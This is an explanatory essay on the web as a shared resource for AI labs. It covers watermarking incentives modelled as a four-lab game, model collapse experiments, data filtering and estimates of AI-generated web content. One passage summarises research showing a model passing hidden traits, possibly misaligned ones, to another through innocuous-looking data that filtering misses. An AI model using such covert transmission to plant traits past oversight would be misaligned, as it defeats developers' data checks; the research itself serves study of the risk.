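# The Web as a Commons for AI Labs: Shared Pollution, Watermarks, Provenance Standards and Antitrust

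## The web as a shared resource for AI developers

Generative AI models learn from examples of text and images, most of which come from the public web. The companies that develop and sell these models (AI labs, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) train them on copies of billions of web pages. Their customers use the models to write articles, product descriptions and forum answers, and publish some of this text on the web. The labs collect that text when they next copy the web. Each lab therefore relies on a resource whose condition depends on what its own customers and its rivals' customers publish.

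Economists call a resource that many parties use and none controls alone a commons. Whoever damages a commons typically keeps the whole benefit of the damaging activity but bears only part of the harm. The harm that falls on others is called an externality. For AI labs, the harm would be worse training data, because models trained on the output of earlier models can lose accuracy and diversity, an effect known as model collapse. A lab could reduce this harm by attaching a machine-readable mark that identifies its output as AI-generated, so that anyone assembling training data can leave it out. But the lab would pay for the marking, while its rivals would share the benefit.

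### How a training crawl works

A training crawl is a mass copy of web pages collected to train models. The best-known public one comes from the non-profit Common Crawl, which releases a new copy about once a month. Its crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, starts from a list of addresses, requests each page much as a browser would, and saves what the server sends back. It then collects addresses for later visits from the links on the saved pages. Site owners can list the crawlers they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt, but the file doesn't block crawlers that ignore it.

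Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawl ran from August 7 to August 20 and captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. Common Crawl had never visited about a third of the addresses (0.7 billion) before, though some of those pages may be old. The raw captures fill about 85 tebibytes in compressed form and the plain text extracted from them fills about 6, so most of what a crawler collects is page code and other material of little use for language models.

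Before training on web pages, developers typically strip out menus and code, remove duplicates, score the remaining pages for quality and mix them with books, software and licensed material. The quality scores can be indirect. For example, WebText, a dataset behind OpenAI's early GPT models, used votes on the discussion site Reddit to select pages. Common Crawl now distributes quality and category labels from IBM's GneissWeb project alongside its archive. Because such filters select for quality, a fluent page written by a model may well pass. It is hard to know from outside how many do. According to *Dream machine* (2026), the large platform companies have mostly not disclosed how far they filter synthetic content out of their training data.

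Labs also run their own crawlers and spend heavily on private data, but *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) points out that they all reuse the same fundamental training sets derived from public data. Common Crawl is the obvious example.

AI labs themselves post very little of the model output that reaches the web. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023), which appeared a few months after the release of ChatGPT, describes how other people put it there. Copywriting tools built on the labs' models fill sites with marketing text and blog posts, publishers add generated images to their pages, and ordinary users draft posts and articles with chatbots. A lab knows what its model generated but usually not where the text ended up. The publisher knows where the text came from but often has no reason to disclose it, and the crawler collects only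 the page. The lab's best chance to mark the text is therefore when the model generates it, before it leaves the lab's servers.

Some publishers also write with the crawler in mind. Common Crawl offers search marketers a free guide to staying visible in the crawls used to train AI systems, which suggests that some publishers want to be in the training data, although others want to be left out.

### Overgrazing and pollution

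The biologist Garrett Hardin made the standard argument about commons in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but all the herdsmen share the loss from the extra grazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore adds animals, and the pasture fails from overgrazing.

Hardin then applied the argument in reverse to pollution, where people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner's share of the damage from his waste costs him less than treating it would, so he discharges it untreated. A pasture can be fenced and privately owned, but air and rivers are hard to fence, so Hardin wanted laws or taxes that make treating waste cheaper than dumping it. He described such measures as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

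Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, object that Hardin treated every jointly owned pasture as open to all. Nobody has the right to exclude anyone from an open-access resource, but common property belongs to a defined group that can exclude others and make rules for its members. Williams is harsher, calling the tragedy of the commons an oversimplification at best and noting that Hardin's real subject was overpopulation, for which he proposed a remedy close to eugenics.

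Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist on that 2003 article, spent decades collecting cases in which users had governed a commons themselves, including fisheries, irrigation systems, forests and groundwater basins. She shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work. She looked for particular rules that worked everywhere but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. Instead, she found that the long-lived systems shared more general features. They had clear boundaries around the resource and around the group entitled to use it. Someone accountable to the users monitored behaviour, and sanctions started low and rose for repeat offenders. Users had a say in the rules and cheap ways to settle disputes, and the government recognised their right to organise.

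Hardin's argument still applies where his assumptions hold. In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, anonymous subjects who could not communicate overused the shared resource badly, but they did much better when she let them talk.

AI labs meet only some of Ostrom's conditions. The leading labs are few and know one another, which helps. But boundaries are hard to draw, because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and produce text with it outside its maker's control. Monitoring is also difficult, because unmarked text doesn't identify the maker of the model that produced it. The labs may also lack the right to organise. Hess and Ostrom recall that US fishing unions tried in the 1950s to limit entry and catches in coastal fisheries. The Department of Justice prosecuted them, and they were found to have violated the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute,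 even though they could hardly have affected prices in an active international fish market.

How well this carries over from fish to text depends on the kind of resource. Hess and Ostrom (2005), in *A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons*, split information into ideas, artifacts and facilities. An idea is a public good in the economist's sense, in that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. An artifact is a particular expression of ideas, such as a book or a web page. Two people cannot easily read the same paper copy at once, but Hess and Ostrom note that many can often use a digital artifact at once. Facilities store the artifacts and make them available, and they do suffer from congestion and wear.

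Under this scheme, crawlers strain the facilities but do not use up the text. Common Crawl copied 2.14 billion pages in August 2026 without removing any of them. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana et al., 2025) cites figures from the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia: crawlers accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic, and bandwidth for multimedia downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024. Crawlers are overgrazing the servers, in Hardin's sense, and fees or limits on the rate of requests would address this.

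Training on web pages leaves them intact, but it can reduce the supply of new ones and change who may read them. Noroozian and colleagues report that six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had fallen by 25% relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available. People who can ask a chatbot stop asking and answering questions in public. More site owners are also blocking crawlers, and crude blocks keep out archives and academic researchers too.

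The AI-generated material that the labs' products add to the web is closer to Hardin's second case, pollution. Unlike sewage, which harms a river whether or not anyone can identify it, AI-generated text harms a training set mainly when the developer cannot tell what it is. A developer who can identify it can leave it out or deliberately keep it. Labs do train on synthetic text that they generate themselves, but they know its origin. The damage is largely a loss of information about origin, so marking is a plausible remedy, and a lab could in principle clean up its own pollution without selling less text.

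Huang and Siddarth argued early on that generative models depend on the digital commons and may also degrade it. Of the seven risks they listed, four directly concern the commons: large amounts of low-quality content, damage to democratic debate, more uniform writing and images, and weaker incentives for people to contribute. The other three were economic concentration, lost or precarious jobs, and unpredictable behaviour from highly capable systems. They acknowledged that researchers had studied few of these risks in the context of generative models and none extensively, so the list is better read as hypotheses than as findings.

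Huang and Siddarth's most concrete evidence predated chatbots. Much of the Scots-language Wikipedia was plainly wrong, and bots had produced most of the Cebuano and Swedish articles. Researchers assumed Wikipedia was good human writing, trained on these pages and got worse models. Huang and Siddarth compared what might happen to the whole web to what nuclear weapons and fossil fuels did to radiocarbon dating, whose standard techniques now fail on samples from after a certain date. They expected little from individual action and proposed consortia that would monitor the commons, set standards and build shared tools for detecting AI-created data. They also warned that incumbents might capture the standards.

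Williams describes the problem as enclosure rather than pollution. He argues that the English commons collapsed because landowners turned shared land into private property over roughly two centuries, not because of overuse, and he thinks AI now makes a similar enclosure of knowledge possible. He concedes that AI leaves the originals in place, but he holds that AI companies turn the commons into private wealth and weaken the communities that maintain it, partly through machine-written spam. The two accounts can both be true, but they point to different remedies. Marking AI-generated text would help keep the web legible but would not change who profits from it.

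Scholars also disagree about the word "commons." Madison, Strandburg and Frischmann (2019), in *Knowledge commons*, reserve it for a way of governing a resource, not for the resource itself. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts the analogy with traditional commons but argues that knowledge is fundamentally different. Huang and Siddarth illustrate his point when they define commons as rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others, and a few paragraphs later describe digital goods as non-rivalrous. This inconsistency does not undermine the pollution argument, which requires only a resource that many people use and that one party can make worse for the rest.

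### A game with four labs

A small game, with made-up figures chosen for easy arithmetic, shows where the incentives go wrong. Suppose four labs produce all the AI-generated text on the web, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. Each percentage point of unmarked text costs every lab 1 unit, in sorting work and in worse models. If a lab marks its text, the others can filter it and the cost of those points disappears. But marking costs that lab k units per point, which covers engineering, slower generation, and customers who leave for a rival whose text nobody can trace.

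With no marking, every lab bears a cost of 100. If k = 2 and the 40% lab marks alone, it saves 40 but pays 80, so it ends up 40 worse off. The other labs face the same ratio, since each percentage point marked saves its maker 1 unit and costs it 2. This holds whatever the other labs do, so no lab marks. But if all four marked, each would save the full 100 and pay only for its own share, so all would be better off.

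| Lab's share of AI text | Marks alone (k = 2) | All four mark (k = 2) | Stays out while the others mark (k = 2) | All four mark (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −40 | +20 | +60 | −20 |
| 30% | −30 | +40 | +70 | +10 |
| 20% | −20 | +60 | +80 | +40 |
| 10% | −10 | +80 | +90 | +70 |

*Gain or loss to each lab, compared with a world where nobody marks.*

More generally, a lab marks voluntarily only if k is below 1, while the four together gain from universal marking as long as k is below 4. The commons problem arises between those values. Near the top of that range, the largest lab loses even when every lab marks. At k = 3, the group gains 100, but the largest lab pays 120 to save 100, so it would refuse even an agreement that everyone was certain to keep. The other three gain 120 between them, so they could compensate it for its loss of 20, in money or by covering part of its marking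 costs, and still come out ahead.

The largest herdsman on a pasture usually has the most reason to look after it, because most of the damage falls on his own animals. For AI labs, the burden of marking text also grows with size. A lab with share s of AI-generated text gains 100 − ks from universal marking, so the largest producer is the first to drop out as k rises.

Cooperation becomes harder if a lab can already recognise its own output privately, for example from logs or an unpublished detector. This is a natural assumption, though it isn't documented for any particular lab. Such a lab can filter out its own text without help, so that text does it no harm, and publishing a detector benefits only its rivals. It therefore gains nothing from marking alone, however little marking costs. In the game, the 40% lab then starts with a harm of 60 instead of 100. At k = 2, marking costs it 80 and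 saves it 60, so it loses 20 even if every lab marks. The four labs' results become −20, +10, +40 and +70, the same as if k were raised by one in the original version.

In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues share the game's assumption that providers contaminate the web in proportion to their commercial success, but not its assumption that all are harmed equally. Companies that collected data before generative AI spread in 2022 hold a clean stock that newcomers cannot get, and platforms with old email, messages or photographs hold even more. If the 40% lab has such a stock, and each unmarked point harms it only half as much as it harms the others, universal marking at k = 2 saves it 50 but costs it 80, leaving it 30 worse off. The lab may even welcome the pollution if dirty data slows its challengers more than it slows the lab.

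So far each lab has chosen only once, but real labs release model after model, and repetition can sustain an agreement that a single round cannot. In the first version with k = 2, suppose that one defection ends cooperation for good. The 40% lab gets 20 in every round if it cooperates, or 60 now and nothing afterwards if it defects. Let d be the value it puts on a unit in the next round relative to a unit today. Cooperation is then worth 20/(1 − d), which is at least 60 only when d is two thirds or more. The thresholds for the smaller labs are lower, at about 0.43, 0.25 and 0.11. If a round lasts a year, an established company with steady plans would probably have a d of at least two thirds, but a lab that fears being overtaken before the next model might not.

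This depends on the other labs noticing a defection. If the largest lab defects and goes undetected for one extra round, the lab collects 60 twice, and the threshold rises from 0.67 to about 0.82. Labs could check on each other fairly cheaply by buying text from every rival and running that rival's detector on it, if they have access to the detector. But Hess and Ostrom point out that writing rules and policing them are themselves public goods, so each lab would like another lab to pay for them.

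The threat to end cooperation permanently is also less credible than the formula implies. After the 40% lab leaves, the other three do no worse by continuing to mark together than by giving up, since their results are 0, +20 and +40. They have reason to continue, and if they do, the defector keeps its 60 in every round. Ostrom and her colleagues never found users in the field relying on such permanent punishment. The systems they studied used the graduated sanctions described above. For labs, a comparable penalty might be a fee or temporary loss of access to the shared detectors, which would hurt a defector without ending the arrangement.

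### Readers and writers

The game includes only harm to labs. It leaves out readers, who encounter unmarked text every day. Burden and colleagues expect information to cost more to check as synthetic text becomes harder to recognise, which would favour people who can afford to check it, and they worry about the effect on political debate. The game also leaves out the volunteers who maintain shared sites. Noroozian and colleagues note that small groups, such as the editors of minority-language encyclopedias, have little time to weed out convincing but faulty contributions.

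The game also leaves out the people who wrote the web. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes models that are trained on most of the available web and then partly compete with human authors in the same fields. Williams expects the people who built the commons to receive payments in the low billions of dollars, most of it from one settlement of about $1.5 billion between Anthropic and book authors, while AI companies hope for revenues in the trillions.

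If each unmarked point also harms readers by a total of 3 units, marking is worthwhile for labs and readers combined up to k = 7, but for the labs alone only up to k = 4. At k = 5, four perfectly cooperative labs would therefore agree not to mark, even though marking would be worthwhile overall. Readers also benefit only from marks they can see. If the labs shared detectors only among themselves, they could clean their training data without helping readers.

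## Model collapse: what training on AI output does to the next model

The game with four labs rests on the assumption that unmarked AI-generated text makes later models worse. Researchers have tested this by training models on the output of earlier ones. The results range from gibberish to no measurable harm, mostly because the experiments differ in what happens to the human-written text.

### The 2024 experiment

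The best-known experiment is dated, and its model was small even at the time. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) started with OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned it, or continued its training on new text, using a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model was trained on that dataset and generated a new one for the model after it, and the process repeated.

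They measured the damage in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had cut it from 115 to 34. Models trained on generated text still learned much of the task but lost some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" in the paper's words. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor.

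The decline is more obvious in the models' sample outputs than in their scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled but relevant paragraph on church architecture. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Shumailov and colleagues also ran the experiment with a penalty on repeated phrases, to rule out repetition as the cause of collapse. Perplexity roughly doubled, and the models remained at least as prone to collapse.

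Researchers distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare cases (the tails of the distribution), from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

### Why copying a copy loses information

The simplest example of model collapse uses a bell curve (a Gaussian) as the model. We draw n numbers from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted mean is the sample's average, m, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance of the points from m. We then draw n new numbers from the fitted curve and repeat the process.

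The fitted variance is too small on average because it is measured from the sample mean m, which minimizes the average squared distance to the sample points, rather than from the true mean μ. The average squared distance from m equals the average squared distance from μ minus (m − μ)². These two terms have expectations σ² and σ²/n, so the expected fitted variance is σ²(1 − 1/n). After t rounds it is σ²(1 − 1/n)^t. With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

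The median run keeps only about 13% of the original variance, which is less than the average, because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor and a few runs that keep much more pull the average up. The mean also drifts from its original value. Its expected squared drift equals the average loss of variance, which is 0.63σ² after a hundred rounds and can never exceed σ².

Shumailov and colleagues proved a more dramatic theorem, in which the variance falls to zero and the expected distance from the original data grows without limit. They estimated the variance by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, the standard correction for small samples. This keeps the expected variance at σ², but the variance still shrinks to zero in almost every run. It also lets the mean drift indefinitely. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that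 the distance grows without limit because of this drift, not because the tails disappear.

Suppose a word appears once in a corpus of M words, and a new corpus is made by drawing M words at random from the old one, with replacement. The chance that the new corpus lacks the word is (1 − 1/M)^M, again about 37%. For a word that appeared five times, the chance is less than 1%. Once a word is missing, it can't reappear in later corpora drawn from the new one. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time until a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original corpus.

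Complete collapse is very slow in this setting. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number of rounds before only one item remains is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, labs could train trillions of models before noticing that collapse had started. But the calculation leaves out the errors that actual language models make in fitting the data, and rare items disappear long before collapse is complete.

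### Replacing the old data or adding to it

All of these calculations assume that each generation's output replaces the data before it. In practice, the older data stays on the web after a model is trained. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacement with accumulation, where each generation's output is added to the original data and all earlier synthetic data.

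Their mathematical analysis uses linear regression, which predicts a number from d inputs. The first model learns from T real examples whose answers contain random noise of variance σ². It then supplies the answers for T new examples, with fresh noise added, to train the next model, and so on. The first model's expected squared error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). If each new dataset replaces the last, the noise adds up, and the nth model's error is n times as large. If data accumulate, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much error as the first batch's did. The nth model's error is then the first model's times 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64.

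| Models trained in sequence | Replace | Replace, but with ever more synthetic data | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Approximate error of the last model, as a multiple of the first model's error.*

The middle column matters because accumulating data also gives later models more to train on. Larger synthetic datasets slow the growth of the error, but the error stays bounded only if the original data remain in the training set.

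Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters trained on short children's stories. Error rose from round to round when they replaced the earlier stories with model output, and stayed level or fell when they added the output to the earlier stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment measured drift from those stories more than distance from human writing. In models trained on pictures of faces, adding the output to the earlier data slowed the damage but did not stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

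Accumulating data indefinitely is expensive, because the hundredth model has to train on a hundred times as much data as the first. Kazdan et al. (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, let the data accumulate but trained each model on a fixed-size sample of it, and performance declined slowly. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, consider this setup the closest match to practice, based on what the developers of Llama, GPT and Phi have published about their data.

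### Small fractions and competing definitions

Even a bounded error can be harmful. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that as little as one synthetic example in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The paper also uses regression, mixing real examples with synthetic ones whose answers are systematically wrong.

If a share p of the examples pulls the model towards an answer that is wrong by δ, the model ends up wrong by about pδ, and its squared error is about p²δ². More data averages out random noise, but this part of the error remains as a floor if the share stays the same. Their formula for very large datasets has the same form, p² times a measure of how far the synthetic data deviate from the real data. If one example in a thousand is synthetic, the floor is a millionth of that measure. Improvement eventually stops, but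 a lab might train for a very long time before the floor became its main problem.

Their definition of synthetic data covers anything drawn from a different distribution than the test data, so in principle human-written text that differs from the test data in this way has the same effect. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) builds on this result and also finds an error floor, but shows that synthetic data can help by reducing another source of error.

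Gerstgrasser and colleagues say collapse is avoidable, while Dohmatob and colleagues say it generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. They can both be right, because the first group defines collapse as error that grows without limit and the second as error that stops falling. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers on collapse. Three concern a model's average error: any rise, a catastrophic rise, or a rise that never stops. Four concern variety: vanishing variance, lost tails, merged or missing categories, and invented content absent from the real data. The last concerns how much extra data helps. By their reading, perplexity in the Wikipedia experiment levelled off at 12.5 to 50% above that of the first model, which they would call collapse only in the sense of invented content.

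They also describe what they consider realistic conditions for pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Compute, data volume and data quality all rise, and synthetic text accumulates alongside human text while the human share falls. Meta, for example, trained successive Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and then 15 trillion tokens. Giving more weight to studies that meet these conditions, they expect no catastrophic or endless rise in average error. They do expect models to lose some rare content, but don't know how much or how fast. The lead author also worked on the accumulation paper, so his preference for that set-up is unsurprising, but the alternative, in which the internet starts afresh with every model, is hard to defend.

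### Experiments with mixed pretraining data

The largest of these experiments comes mainly from Meta. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text: web pages that a model had rephrased, and "textbook" chapters that it had written from keywords and outlines.

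At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss (prediction error) 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone had no such advantage. Textbook chapters did much worse. A mix with one third textbook chapters overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two thirds never caught up, and textbook chapters alone were clearly harmful. Kang and colleagues see the pattern of model collapse in the textbook results but not in the rephrased-text results, plausibly because rephrased pages keep the variety of their source pages, while textbook chapters draw on what the model writing them already knows.

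Studies disagree on whether larger models cope better with synthetic data. Kang and colleagues found them less tolerant of a high synthetic share. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that the safe share rose with the logarithm of model size, in models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters trained on up to 50% synthetic data. In theoretical work, Dohmatob and colleagues predict that greater size usually makes collapse worse but can reduce it beyond a certain threshold.

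Those experiments cover a single round of training. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) reports a ten-generation experiment on C4, a cleaned web dataset, with synthetic shares from 10 to 90%. The researchers fitted a formula in which the logarithm of perplexity rises in each generation by 0.181 times the square of the synthetic share. After ten generations, the formula implies perplexity about 2% higher at a share of 10%, 12% higher at 25%, 57% higher at 50%, and more than four times as high at 90%. The researchers had already derived the squared form and a coefficient of 0.183 from their own theory, so the figures for low shares depend on that form.

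The researchers in these experiments generated the synthetic text themselves. AI-generated text on the web is different because people have chosen what to publish and often edited it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, published some direct evidence about this text in its 2024 *FineWeb* report. It trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on each Common Crawl release, 192 models in all. Phrases that ChatGPT uses often, such as "rich tapestry", became much more frequent in crawls after early 2023, yet models trained on the latest crawls were among the better ones. Hugging Face concluded only that the synthetic text didn't seem to do drastic harm, and warned that much larger training runs might turn out differently.

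### How labs limit their exposure

Labs can protect their own training data without cleaning up the web. Most of the methods they use also serve other purposes.

The most common filters screen for quality. To build its FineWeb-Edu dataset, Hugging Face had Llama 3 rate about half a million pages for educational value and trained a small classifier on the ratings. The classifier rejected 92% of a collection of 15 trillion tokens. Running it took 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or $18,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. That is a negligible expense for a large lab, but these filters still let through text that causes problems.

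A quality filter may even favour the style that language models write in. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reformatted pages to resemble Wikipedia articles, and the FineWeb-Edu filter reversed its decision on about 7% of them, letting in pages it would otherwise have rejected. Chatbots write in much the same style when asked for a clear, well-organised article.

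Other filters select for variety. In *Learning by Surprise*, Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned models on documents drawn from both human and AI-generated text. Choosing the documents that the model predicted least well worked about as well as using only human text, and did not require identifying the AI-generated documents. *No Model Required* (2026) proposes a filter that needs less computation because it measures the text's variety without using a model. It also cites an earlier finding that selecting for grammatically acceptable sentences can make collapse worse. Filters for variety have mostly been shown to work in fine-tuning, which uses far less data than pretraining.

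Filtering may matter less at very large scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that with enough compute, up to around 10^30 arithmetic operations, models trained on raw Common Crawl text outperform those trained on the filtered versions it tested. But that text dates from before 2023 and probably contains little AI-generated material, so the projection may not hold for newer crawls.

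Older archives are the most reliable source of human-written text. Schaeffer and colleagues say the leading labs have already collected them, although newcomers may find this harder. But an archive from 2022 contains nothing about later events, so every lab still needs recent text. Some of it can come from licences or from a company's own services. Vu and colleagues quote Meta as saying that Llama 4's training data included "licensed data and information from Meta's products and services".

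Labs also make synthetic text on purpose. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker Nvidia argue that filters that discard 90% of a crawl leave too little text for long training runs, so they had models rephrase web pages to get more from the crawl. *BeyondWeb* (2025) takes the same approach and warns that good synthetic text is hard to make and can be extremely expensive. In *Escaping Collapse*, Babakniya (2025) studies how much curation synthetic data need, since performance can level off or collapse without it.

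### What passes between different labs' models

In most collapse experiments, each model learns from the output of its own predecessors, but on the web each lab also collects its rivals' output. Vu and colleagues modelled several companies that each hold private data and share a public dataset. The companies' models add text to a common pool, and each company mixes text from the pool with its original data for the next update. The models learned concepts missing from their own data, but they also became more alike on the tasks they shared.

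AI-generated text can have a positive externality. If one lab licenses a large medical archive, some of what its model learns from the archive reaches rival labs when they train on articles that the first lab's customers publish. The rivals benefit from the archive without paying for it.

Errors spread the same way. If one model invents a fact and several websites publish it, the next crawl collects what looks like independent confirmation. Later models from different labs may then repeat the error, so comparing their answers is a weaker check than it appears. Style spreads too. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect earlier models to shape the style and norms of later ones, and they estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026.

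A model can pass some traits to another through text that shows no sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls as well, and filtering the numbers by meaning would not have removed the preference. Misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct a model's developers didn't intend, could spread in the same way through data that looked harmless.

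Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model, which is an important limit for the web. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested this with an ability instead of a preference. A teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a student with the same base was trained on its answers. In the best set-up, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27% to 59.8%. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison model whose teacher had not been trained to count letters.

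Later results differ on how general this effect is. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a 2026 result by Draganov and colleagues in which traits did pass between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, pretraining, which adjusts all the parameters, may not produce it. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues don't know the mechanism and acknowledge that traits such as a favourite animal are very simple.

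Rival labs train their own base models, so hidden traits probably seldom pass between them through the web. Companies that fine-tune the same open-weight model and collect one another's output are the most exposed. Even these companies would train on that output mixed with a lot of other text, whereas the student models in these experiments trained only on their teacher's output.

### How large the harm to labs is

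The evidence does not support the forecast that AI-generated text will make future models useless. That would happen only if labs discarded the human text when training each new generation, and they have no reason to do so. Models have also kept improving as AI-generated text has spread. This is weak evidence, though, because labs improved their methods and added compute over the same years, and nobody outside the labs can tell how good the models would have been with cleaner data.

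The formula from *The Economics of Model Collapse* predicts that perplexity rises by roughly 1% per generation when 25% of the training data is synthetic, which is close to the share of pages that Visokay and colleagues found. The rise could be smaller for a large lab, because filters and older archives reduce the synthetic share that reaches its models, and because many of those pages are partly written by humans. It could be larger for rare languages and obscure facts, whose loss has little effect on the average. No public experiment has followed a frontier-sized model through several generations, so the estimate is based on much smaller experiments.

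Both that formula and Dohmatob and colleagues' error floor grow with the square of the synthetic share, while in the four-lab game every percentage point did the same harm. If the square is right, going from 10 to 20% does three times as much harm as going from zero to 10%, and going from 50 to 60% does eleven times as much. Each additional unmarked page therefore does little harm while the synthetic share is small, and more as the share grows. A lab deciding now whether to mark its output sees mostly the small harm, but the pages its customers publish this year can still turn up in crawls many years later, when each of them does more damage.

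## How much of the web is AI-generated

If the harm to future models grows with the square of the synthetic share of the web, both the size of that share and its growth rate matter. Visokay and colleagues have made the most careful estimate so far. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026 and used detectors to identify pages that a language model had written or edited. After correcting for detector errors, they estimated that such pages made up 23.6% of the total in August 2026, up from almost nothing before 2022.

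The share of pages containing AI-generated text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If the later rate held, half of all pages would contain such text by late 2029.

These figures cover only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. They leave out most social media, anything behind a login and any site that blocks the crawler. If publishers who employ human writers block crawlers more often than other site owners, the crawled web will contain a larger share of AI-generated text than the web as a whole.

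### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-generated text that it catches, and its specificity is the share of human text that it lets pass. The pages it flags are a mixture of AI pages it caught and human pages it got wrong:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

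Suppose a detector flags 20% of pages, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98. The true share is 0.18/0.83, or about 21.7%. Out of 1,000 pages, 217 are AI-generated and the detector catches 184 of them. It also wrongly flags 16 of the 783 human-written pages, for a total of 200 flagged pages.

Here the two kinds of error nearly cancel, but they don't when AI-generated text is rare. If the same detector flags 3% of pages, the estimated true share is 1.2%, and about two thirds of the flags are wrong. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed error rates. With 20% of pages flagged, a specificity of 0.95 instead of 0.98 would lower the estimate to 18.8%, while a sensitivity of 0.70 instead of 0.85 would raise it to 26.5%.

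Visokay and colleagues used a version of this correction with separate error rates for different kinds of pages. Their main detector was Open Pangram, a free model from the company Pangram. To measure its specificity, they ran it on 30 crawls from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI-generated text, and treated nearly every flag as a mistake. They had set the detector to flag 1% of human text in benchmark tests, but on the old crawls it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Pangram's newer commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, which supports treating Open Pangram's flags as errors.

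In sensitivity tests on text known to be AI-generated, Open Pangram caught about 73% of the fully AI-generated English text in collections it had not trained on, but only 36% of the AI-generated text in other languages. At that rate, there are almost three AI-generated pages in those languages for every one it catches.

This estimate is weak mainly because the detector's error rates may have changed since 2022, and old crawls can't be used to check. If the detector flags more pages, there could be more AI-generated text, or the detector could be mistaking more human writing for AI, perhaps because people have picked up habits from chatbots. The published model lets the error rates change once, after 2021, and 15 versions of it gave estimates between 22.3 and 24.2%. But when a small pilot let specificity (the share of human writing correctly identified as human) drift gradually, the estimates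 ranged from 9 to 22%. The uncertainty is therefore much wider than the published interval of 22.9 to 24.4%.

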